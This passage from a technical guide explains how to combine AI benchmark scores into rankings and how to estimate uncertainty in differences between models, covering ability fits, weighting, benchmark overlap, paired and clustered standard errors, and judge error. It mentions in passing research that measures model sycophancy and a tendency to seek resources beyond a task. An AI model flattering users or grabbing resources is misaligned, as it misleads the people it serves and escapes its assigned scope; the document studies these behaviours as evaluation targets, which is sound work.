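with C_m for the model's ability, D_b for the benchmark's difficulty and α_b for its slope. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between the expected and published scores, with a small penalty on large values.

The data can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

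The expected scores on WinoGrande are then 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would be 23% and 88%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 64 on the harder benchmark. An average of raw scores would therefore give far more weight to the harder benchmark, but the fitted curve accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

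The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. This rescaling doesn't affect the ranking.

Estimated ability scores have no direct meaning, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining many benchmarks without tying ability to an outside measure. A buyer can use a harmful-response rate of 2% to estimate how many failures to expect on similar requests, but can't do this with an index score of 150.

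### Missing scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The fit uses only the available scores. To have enough overlap, they kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

Suppose one model has only a WinoGrande score, of 80%, and another has only a score on the invented harder benchmark, of 50%. A simple average ranks the first model higher. Solving the formula gives abilities of 1.39 for the first and 2 for the second, so ranking by estimated ability puts the second model higher. This works only because other models have scores on both benchmarks, and those scores show how much harder one is than the other.

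Voting rules can also handle missing scores. Copeland and minimax compare two models on the metrics for which both have scores. Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random from GLUE and SuperGLUE and found that Copeland's ranking of the top seven systems changed less than a ranking by mean score with medians filling the gaps. However, these rules don't account for how hard the missing tests were.

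Neither method is reliable if the missing results aren't missing at random. If a developer publishes only the results on which its model did unusually well, the fit will overestimate the model's ability. This is a particular problem for safety results, because companies choose which tests to report.

Adding a model can still reorder two older models with similar estimated abilities, because it changes the estimated difficulties and slopes. The effect should shrink as the number of models grows, but it is largest for new benchmarks with few results. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks because most models still score near zero on them.

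### When safety and capability diverge

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this and compared the expected scores with the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The single ability still predicted most scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks that had more than 25 results.

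That success came from capability benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* lists the index's areas as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and none of the benchmarks in the paper tests harmlessness. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to get lower, less safe scores on the sycophancy test. If an evaluator added this test to the 38 benchmarks, the capability tests would largely determine the ability estimate, and the fit would probably give the sycophancy test a negative slope.

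With a slope of −1 and a difficulty of 2, a model with an ability of 1 would have an expected sycophancy score of 73%, and one with an ability of 3 would have 27%. The formula would treat sycophancy as evidence of ability and lower its estimate of a capable model for not flattering users. Requiring positive slopes would avoid this, but the slope would then shrink towards zero and the test would hardly affect the ranking.

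Fitting the formula to safety tests alone might not solve the problem either. TruthfulQA scores rose with capability in the same study, so that benchmark and the sycophancy test are unlikely to measure one common trait. An evaluator could give each model two abilities, one for safety and one for capability, with a separate slope for each on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest multidimensional versions like this as future work. They would need several safety benchmarks run on many of the same models, and an evaluator who wanted a single ranking would still have to decide how to weight the two abilities.

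## Checking how far the ranking depends on weights and on the choice of benchmarks

Giving every benchmark the same weight can look neutral, but it means that a point on one benchmark is worth exactly as much as a point on any other. In the invented table, X, Y and Z score 98, 95 and 97 on harmlessness, 90, 88 and 87 on honesty, and 60, 72 and 70 on accuracy. If accuracy gets weight w and the other two metrics split the rest equally, the weighted averages are

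X: 94 − 34w, Y: 91.5 − 19.5w, Z: 92 − 22w.

X leads when w is below 0.167, Z leads between 0.167 and 0.20, and Y leads above 0.20. With equal weights, w is 0.33, so a small change in w wouldn't change the winner. But a safety team that gave accuracy 15% of the weight would choose X, which comes last under equal weights.

The choice of benchmarks also sets weights. Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of 0, and adding a near-copy of one counts the same thing twice. Suppose the evaluator adds a second harmlessness test on which the three models score exactly as they did on the first. With equal weights on the four tests, Z replaces Y in first place, with 87.75 to Y's 87.5 and X's 86.5, even though the new test adds no information.

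### Measuring the overlap between benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) looked for this kind of overlap in 22 benchmarks. Their main example is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. BBH and MuSR test reasoning, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of 14 subjects, GPQA tests science, MATH tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. None of the six is a safety test. The analysis covers 4,576 models.

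Sha and Zhao measure breadth by effective dimensionality (ED). They put the scores in a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model, subtract each row's mean, and find the principal components. If λᵢ is the share of the variance along component i, then

ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ².

If all the benchmarks rank the models along a single line, one component has all the variance and ED is 1. Six components with equal variance give an ED of 6, and two components with 90% and 10% of the variance give 1.22.

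The leaderboard's six scores have an ED of 1.66, which Sha and Zhao round to 1.7, so they separate models about as well as two unrelated tests would. The largest component has 75.6% of the variance, which limits ED to between 1.58 and 1.71 however the rest is divided. Sha and Zhao recommend ED as a quick check for overlap, not as a count of abilities.

ED could also understate the breadth of a safety suite. The formula removes differences in the benchmarks' means but not in their spreads, so a test that nearly every model passes barely affects ED. That test might still be the only one that detects a rare and serious failure.

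BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most clearly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between their scores. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models, such as the Qwen family or models above 30 billion parameters. Each benchmark has a sixth of the weight, so whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro both measure gets about a third. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

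Category names are a poor guide to overlap. Within MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two subjects averages 0.95 and is 0.99 for mathematics and physics. The 20 categories of another benchmark, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, cluster into seven groups.

Sha and Zhao acknowledge that a high correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same ability. Today's models might refuse weapons requests and fraud requests at similar rates because developers train both refusals together. A model trained to refuse only one kind of request would then score differently on the two benchmarks. Keeping both benchmarks and splitting one weight between them is therefore often better than deleting one.

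### Dropping and reweighting benchmarks on one leaderboard

Sha and Zhao recalculated the leaderboard's ranking from different sets of benchmarks and compared each result with the ranking from all six. The last column below is calculated from τ, ignoring ties.

| Benchmarks kept | τ with the full ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All except MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| All except IFEval | 0.83 | 8.5% |
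| Best set of four: IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro | 0.943 | 2.9% |
| IFEval, MATH, MuSR | 0.837 | 8.2% |
| Worst set of four | 0.764 | 11.8% |

Removing even the most redundant benchmark, MMLU-Pro, moves the leader to fourth place and puts a variant of Qwen2.5-72B first. Nine of the original top ten models stay there, but 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. When the ranking uses only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, five of the original top ten remain in the top ten.

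The four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking include both BBH and MMLU-Pro, although these two are nearly interchangeable. The full ranking counts their shared ability twice, so a smaller set matches it best when it does too. Agreement with the full ranking is therefore a poor reason to keep a benchmark.

The team also drew 10,000 sets of random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate positive weights that add up to 1. A larger α keeps the weights closer to equal, and α = 1 makes every set of weights equally likely. The middle column gives the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 16.7%, calculated from the distribution's formula.

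| α | Spread of each weight (points) | Draws in which the leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
| 1 | 14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 63% |

The 38% figure includes many weightings that are hard to defend. At α = 1, one of the six benchmarks gets more than half the total weight in 19% of draws. The 12% figure is a better guide for someone who thinks the weights should be roughly equal, but it still means that small, reasonable changes to the weights would replace the winner about one time in eight.

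Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their results can't show whether this is true, because they report τ for the sets of benchmarks but changes in first place for the weights. The two choices also overlap, since dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it zero weight.

First place changes especially easily on this leaderboard because many of the entries are close variants of the same models. The study's more than 8,400 evaluations cover only about 700 model families. If several versions of one model score almost the same, a slight change in the weights can change which one ranks first, but this matters little to a user. At α = 1, 23 models came first in at least one draw, but Sha and Zhao don't report how many families they came from.

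*AI Cartography* (2026) finds a similar contrast between the top of a leaderboard and the rest. It re-ranked models by an estimate of their general ability, and the new ranking correlated with the old one (ρ = 0.86, τ = 0.66). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues used the term "benchmark lottery" for cases where a method looks superior because it suits the tasks that a research community happens to have adopted. When they tested 70 combinations of SuperGLUE tasks, almost 60 gave different orders for the top three or top five. They also argue that averaging over a suite favours well-rounded models over models that excel at one task. Whether that is a fault depends on the user. A hospital that needs only accurate summaries may want the specialist, but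 a company choosing a public chatbot has good reason to want a model without serious weaknesses.

### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Counting something twice is a risk when benchmarks agree too closely. When they disagree, no average can represent all of them well. Sha and Zhao prove a limit for two benchmarks. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ (here an ordinary Pearson correlation). A weighted sum c = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ then has a correlation with s₁ of

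(w₁ + w₂ρ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ).

The correlation with s₂ is the same with w₁ and w₂ swapped. Shifting weight to one benchmark raises its correlation with the sum and lowers the other's, so the lower of the two is highest when the weights are equal. Setting w₁ = w₂ gives (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ), which simplifies to

√((1 + ρ)/2).

No positive weights can make the composite correlate more strongly than this with both benchmarks.

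| Correlation between the benchmarks | Highest correlation with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | 0.42 |

The −0.64 is the correlation between MATH and MuSR scores in a selected group of 188 models. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation is about +0.5. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size in their introduction, but their checks don't support that. Controlling for size barely changes the correlation among the 188 models (−0.625) and leaves it positive across all 4,576 (+0.32). The selection of the 188 models seems a likelier explanation. Sha and Zhao also apply the limit to Spearman correlations, although the proof is for Pearson correlations, so the 0.42 is approximate.

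Alignment metrics can conflict just as strongly. In *Safetywashing*, scores on the sycophancy benchmark correlated at −0.67 with general capability. An average of the two could therefore correlate at only about 0.41 with each, and a reader who saw only that average would learn little about either. For such a pair, reporting both scores is more useful than searching for better weights.

### Two orders that survived reweighting

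In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) tested seven models as managers of a simulated online clothing shop. The composite score is 70% business results, 20% reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% continuity (whether the model keeps working until the end). They recalculated it with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and again with business results alone. The last column gives scores on a separate task lasting a full simulated year.

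| Model | Business | Reliability | 70/20/10 | 50/40/10 | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.783 |
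| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 | 0.862 |

Across the three weightings, the ranking changes only when reliability gets 40% of the weight, which makes Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol switch places. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, and 20 of the 21 pairs of models are in the same order on business as on reliability. No positive weights could reverse those 20 pairs, so the weightings only tested the order of Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol. With continuity at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini once reliability has more than about 31% of the weight.

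The ranking depends more on the choice of tasks. Four different models have the best score on at least one of the eleven short tasks. In a recalculation from the published task scores, DeepSeek stays first no matter which single task is left out, but Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 0.001 when both the steady-trading task and the one that starts with rebuilding the shop are left out. Five of the 21 pairs of models switch order between the short tasks and the full year, but Raghuvanshi and colleagues also changed the software that connects the models to the shop, so task length may not be the cause.

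The second stable order is a ranking of judges. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges whether the actions of AI agents complied with a written safety policy, then rewrote the policy. Their score for each judge subtracts points for three faults:

- verdicts that change when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, beyond the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is run again (40% of the weight)
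- verdicts that change in the wrong direction when the policy becomes more lenient (30%)
- the share of all changed verdicts that involve a clear case and a rewording with the same meaning (30%)

GPT-5.4-mini came first of four judges with a score of 0.70, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.47. Weng and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of weights, with every set equally likely, and report that GPT-5.4-mini came first in "essentially every draw". A calculation from the published components supports this, since GPT-5.4-mini would lose first place in only 1% to 2% of draws, when nearly all the weight falls on the second fault. The paper's explanation, that GPT-5.4-mini did better than the others on all three components, is wrong, because it was the only judge with a verdict that changed in the wrong direction (one out of 123).

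The result also depends on which judges are in the comparison. Weng and colleagues tested a larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, but left it out of the random weightings. It had no measurable excess of the first fault and none of the second, but 31% on the third, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4-mini. Had it been included, GPT-5.4-mini would have come first in about 87% of draws by the same calculation. Under a second safety policy with the original weights, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.64, so changing the test material reversed their order, which almost no change of weights could do.

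These orders are more stable than the Open LLM Leaderboard's, partly because they rank only seven models or four judges, many of them separated by fairly large gaps. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how far a prompt changes a model's style of expression, reports a ranking of intermediate stability. The top four models were the same under every composite rule it tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. Equal weights gave a ranking with a τ of 0.929 against the published one.

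### Running the checks

The first check is to drop one benchmark at a time and rank the models again. In the invented table, with equal weights on the remaining two metrics, the results are:

| Metric dropped | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 | Y, Z, X |
| Harmlessness | 75.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | Y, Z, X |
| Honesty | 79.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | Y and Z tie, X |
| Accuracy | 94.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 | X, Z, Y |

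Y's lead over X depends entirely on accuracy. EMERGE used the same check on its training datasets. If two benchmarks overlap heavily, the evaluator should also drop them together, because if only one is dropped, the other still measures the same ability.

The second check is to draw many sets of weights from a stated range. The range should cover the weights that informed people might defend, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the scores. For example, it could require every metric to have at least 20% of the total weight. The scores must be on their final scale before the evaluator draws the weights.

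The evaluator then reports how often each model ranks first and how often each pair of models switches order. For X, Y and Z, the evaluator can use geometry to calculate the exact shares that many random draws would approach.

| Result | Any weights | At least 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 27% | 0% |
| Y first | 55% | 81% |
| Z first | 18% | 19% |
| X above Y | 31% | 0% |
| X above Z | 30% | 0% |
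| Z above Y | 33% | 19% |

Any of the three could rank first if the weights are unrestricted. If every metric gets at least 20% of the weight, X never ranks ahead of Y or Z. An evaluator who accepts that minimum can rule out X but should report that the order of Y and Z still depends on the weights.

The 81% is the share of the chosen range of weights in which Y has the highest average, not the probability that Y is the best model. A different range would give a different figure. The figure also doesn't account for how the scores could change with a new sample of questions. Voting rules need these checks too, because they usually give each metric one vote, so two overlapping metrics count the same thing twice.

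### Where the weights should come from

For safety metrics, severity of harm seems the most defensible starting point for choosing weights. If an evaluator wants the average to reflect expected harm, each harmful-response rate should be weighted in proportion to the product of how often people make that kind of request and how much harm one bad response does. Suppose requests that might produce insults are 1,000 times as common as requests for help with weapons, and one useful answer about weapons does 1,000 times as much harm as one insult. The two metrics then get equal weight. If the answer about weapons does 10,000 times as much harm, the weapons metric gets ten times the weight of the insult metric.

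Estimates of severity can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the range of weights tested should be at least that wide. For the gravest harms, such as those involving weapons, a pass threshold avoids having to weigh them against minor harms such as insults.

Users' needs are a better basis for weighting metrics such as accuracy and over-refusal. A tutoring company may care most about factual errors, while a security firm may lose more from refusals of legitimate requests. A public leaderboard serves both, so no single set of weights can suit all its readers. Weng and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, estimating weights from the costs of real mistakes. An evaluator would measure the components and the later costs for several judges, find the non-negative weights that best predict those costs, and test the weights on judges from other families.

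Weights can also come from preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* introduces BenchAlign, which learns a separate weight for each of 21,065 questions from five of the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks. A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For each pair in which model i ranks above model j in the target ranking, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

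where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores. Training adjusts the weights until preferred models tend to score higher. Nothing in this loss keeps the weights positive, so a correct answer to some questions could lower a model's score.

The study learned weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. For helpfulness, the correlation with the target ranking rose from 0.33 with unweighted questions to 0.71 with learned weights. Using only the task that best matched the target gave 0.50. For honesty, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73. When the helpfulness preferences came from a different reward model, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.39, so the method works less well when the original benchmarks contain little information about what people want.

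These preferences came from reward models rather than directly from people. The reward models scored each language model's responses to IFEval's prompts, and those scores formed the target ranking. The learned weights may therefore reproduce the reward models' biases, such as higher scores for a particular style. The method also first needs a reliable target ranking for many models. The researchers estimate that this takes about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Some groups of about 20 models worked as well, but the researchers could identify them only by checking the results afterwards.

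Weights learned from user preferences are more promising for helpfulness than for safety. Most users never ask for help with a weapon, so their preferences contain little information about how a model would respond to such a request. The learned weights could therefore be close to zero for the questions that matter most for preventing serious harm.

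## Estimating the uncertainty of a difference between two models

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 500 prompts to two models and scores one response to each. Model A gives 40 harmful responses (8%) and model B gives 55 (11%). These invented counts show how the results line up prompt by prompt:

| | B harmful | B harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A harmless | 25 | 435 | 460 |
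| Total | 55 | 445 | 500 |

Model A looks safer than model B by 3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is 3.6, 2.3 or 4.0 points, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the prompts. The data support the claim that A is safer only under the assumption that gives a margin of 2.3 points.

### Prompts, responses and the judge

The measured rates can differ from the true ones because another sample of prompts might be harder for A, both models generate text partly at random, and the judge can mislabel a response.

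Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the effect of the prompts from that of the responses. Let y be a model's score on a prompt, 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and let x be its average score over many responses to that prompt. Then

Var(y) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)],

where Var(x) is the variance between prompts and E[x(1 − x)] is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. A's 8% could come from an 8% chance of harm on every prompt, which would make all the variance response variance. It could also come from 40 prompts that always produce harm and 460 that never do, which would make it all prompt variance. The total is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 either way, and one response per prompt can't show which is right.

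A claim about only these 500 prompts has to allow for variation in the responses and the judge's scores, but the sampling of prompts adds uncertainty only if the claim extends beyond them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and estimates it separately from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on a wider population of similar questions. Safety claims are nearly always about requests outside the benchmark, so they need generalized accuracy.

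Some published confidence intervals don't account for the choice of prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling only the attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard also account only for variation between repeated runs. Those intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but they separated none once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

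### The standard error of a rate and of a difference

If the prompts are independent, the sum of n scores has a variance of n·Var(y). Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves Var(y)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √(Var(y)/n) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The last form applies when every score is 0 or 1 and their mean is p. It gives a standard error of 1.21 percentage points for A and 1.40 for B. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the 95% interval is 5.6% to 10.4% for A and 8.3% to 13.7% for B.

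The overlap between these intervals does not show that the models are equally safe, so the evaluator needs an interval for the difference itself. The variances of two independent rates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.21² + 1.40²) = 1.85 points and the margin is 1.96 × 1.85 = 3.6 points. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points and includes zero.

That calculation would be right if A and B had answered different prompts. Since they answered the same ones, the evaluator can subtract the scores on each prompt and treat the differences as a single sample. With d = y_B − y_A, the 25 prompts on which only B failed give +1, the 10 on which only A failed give −1, and the other 465 give 0. The mean is 0.03 and the variance is

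Var(d) = (25 + 10)/500 − 0.03² = 0.0691.

The standard error is √(0.0691/500), or 1.18 points. The margin falls to 2.3 points, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points and no longer includes zero.

The gain comes from the covariance between the models' scores:

Var(y_B − y_A) = Var(y_A) + Var(y_B) − 2 Cov(y_A, y_B).

A and B tend to fail on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.60, so the variation from shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. Random variation in the responses doesn't cancel, because each model generates them separately.

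Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was close to the standard error of one model's score. The same is true in the example, where the standard error is 1.18 points for the difference and 1.21 for A's score. A reader who has only the published totals can use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the standard error of the difference, but Wang's result comes from tests of correctness, such as coding and mathematics, and might not hold for refusals.

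The same totals can produce very different paired margins. The margin would be 1.5 points if B had failed on all 40 of the prompts A failed on plus 15 others, but 3.8 points if the two models had no failures in common. Evaluators should therefore publish every model's score on every prompt, so that others can calculate the correct margin.

### Prompts that come in groups

Both margins assume that the 500 prompts are independent, but many safety benchmarks contain several versions of each request, such as paraphrases or translations. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 requests, each worded five ways. If B answers one wording of a request that A refuses, it will probably answer others too, so the five differences give less information than differences on five separate requests would.

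Let m be the number of wordings per request and c the correlation between the differences for two wordings of one request. The sum of m such differences has a variance of m·Var(d) from the individual terms and m(m − 1)·c·Var(d) from the pairs. Compared with independent prompts, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 5 and c = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the 500 prompts are worth about 167 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.18 × √3 = 2.04 points.

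| Assumption | Standard error | 95% margin | Interval for B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 1.85 | 3.6 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Same prompts, all independent | 1.18 | 2.3 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Same prompts, 100 requests in five wordings | 2.04 | 4.0 | −1.0 to 7.0 |

Here the last row is correct, and the evidence that A is safer is no longer strong enough to exclude zero.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess c, because Miller's clustered formula takes the correlation from the data. It subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each request, squares these sums and adds the squares:

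SE = (1/n) √( Σ_requests ( Σ_wordings (d − d̄) )² ).

For single scores rather than differences, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on a multilingual mathematics test, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

The correlation can be very high or close to zero. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many school mathematics problems from each template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within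 a project was about 0.03.

These correlations are also for single scores. Differences between models may correlate less, because two models tend to score low on the same templates and pairing removes this shared difficulty. Qiu's results on SWE-bench suggest this, since the typical correlation fell to about 0.01 after accounting for task difficulty. The 0.5 in the example is an assumption that an evaluator should check against real data.

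Miller's formula needs many groups to work well. Qiu tested a similar method that resamples whole groups from the evaluated data. Its 95% intervals contained the target 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. This coverage fell to 53% when 40 programming tasks came from two projects, and to zero when they came from a single project, because differences between projects can't be estimated from one project. Estimating the correlation beforehand on other data and widening the ordinary interval to match gave coverage of 93% to 98% on the mathematics problems and 94% to 95% on the programming tasks. For a benchmark with only ten or twenty distinct requests, it therefore seems better to estimate the correlation from a larger set of similar requests.

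Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies grouped analysis to safety. He wrote 30 questions on each of two traits, such as whether a model seeks resources beyond its task, used six paraphrases of each question, and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. As a check, every model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice on the resources questions, once on the other trait and never on a set of harmful requests. Chance alone should produce about two such errors in 40. Because both sets of answers came from the same questions, this checks whether the intervals account for randomness in the responses, but not whether they account for the choice of questions.

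### Several responses to each prompt

If the evaluator collects K responses from each model to each prompt and averages them, the standard error becomes

SE = √( (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / n ).

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference between prompts, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average response variances of the two models. Repeating the prompts reduces only the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B². If they account for two-thirds of the 0.0691 in the example and the prompts are independent, four responses per prompt would cut the margin from 2.3 to 1.6 points, and unlimited responses to 1.3.

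The evaluator has to average the four responses to each prompt before calculating the standard error. Treating each model's 2,000 responses as independent would give a margin of about 1.2 points, which is too small because the four responses to each prompt also form a cluster.

Miller recommends repeated sampling but does not measure how much it helps on real benchmarks. Wang does, and finds that in paired comparisons, responses usually contributed more variance than prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with an unpaired test and one response per problem. Using a paired test or averaging several responses per problem reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data include no safety tests, so a developer should first check on a small set of prompts whether sampling several responses helps.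 Extra responses will add little if a model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers a given request.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, also removes the random variation, but Miller advises against it unless the model will run that way in use. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the response variance, which averaging can remove, is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now between questions, where averaging can't reduce it. Wang found similarly that lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 on a code-reasoning benchmark moved variance from the responses to the questions and left the total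 about the same.

The average can change as well. In another of Miller's examples, the chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero. A harmful-response rate could fall instead. A model that answers a dangerous request 20% of the time would always refuse it at temperature zero, so the test would miss the risk.

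For multiple-choice questions that a model answers in one token, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct option as the score, which removes the response variance without extra computation. This doesn't work for the long free-text responses in most tests of harmful requests.

### How much the judge adds

If the judge catches the same share s of harmful responses from both models and wrongly flags the same share f of harmless ones, the formula from the discussion of judges gives

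measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

The wrongly flagged responses add about the same amount to both rates, so they largely cancel in the difference. With s = 90% and f = 5%, the measured difference of 3 points corresponds to a true difference of 3.5. Kaplan makes a related argument for comparing a model before and after a change, except for changes the judge can't detect at all.

The cancellation fails when the judge makes different errors on different models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on its input, so an evaluator can't in general measure them on one agent and apply them to another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and allows them to vary between kinds of output.

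Even with 400 labelled harmless responses per model, each estimate of f has a standard error of 1.1 points, as calculated earlier. If both estimates are 5% and s is treated as known exactly, the corrected difference is 3.5 points. Combining the errors in f with the paired sampling error gives a margin of 4.3 points. If the evaluator could assume that f is the same for both models, the margin would be 2.7 points. Whether the interval includes zero depends on this assumption, so the evaluator should state it.

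Messing measured how much the choice of judge matters for a safety score. He took responses from four models to 36 prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judges score each response with several versions of the judge's instructions. Judge choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and judges' different reactions to the wording of the instructions added 12.4%. In this analysis and one of political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than his corrected ones, so the corrected errors were two to three times as large. (Kaplan quotes an earlier figure from Messing of 40% to 60%.)

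Messing changed the judge, whereas Kaplan had one judge score the same responses twice. This difference explains why Kaplan's finding that the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variance in his comparisons seems to contradict Messing. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time, which shows that it is consistent, but not that another judge would agree with it.

Messing's percentages probably overstate the problem for a difference between two models. A strict judge raises both models' rates, so much of the 43.8% would cancel. The tendency of some judges to be stricter with one model than the other would remain, and his analysis doesn't estimate it. That tendency can be large, as it was for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in Zhang's study of judge prompts. The most direct check is to calculate the paired difference separately for each judge and see whether it has the same sign under all of them.

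Messing also simulated tests of different sizes on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. The target was the average verdict of three judges with five versions of their instructions. Intervals based on one judge and one version contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample gave a narrower interval around the wrong value.

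On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge, Messing traced 80% of the variance to the questions and 2.7% to the wording of the prompt. These figures exclude a wording that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to run past the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share from wording to 70%. For safety tests, his projections support adding judges before adding prompts. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

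### When failures are rare

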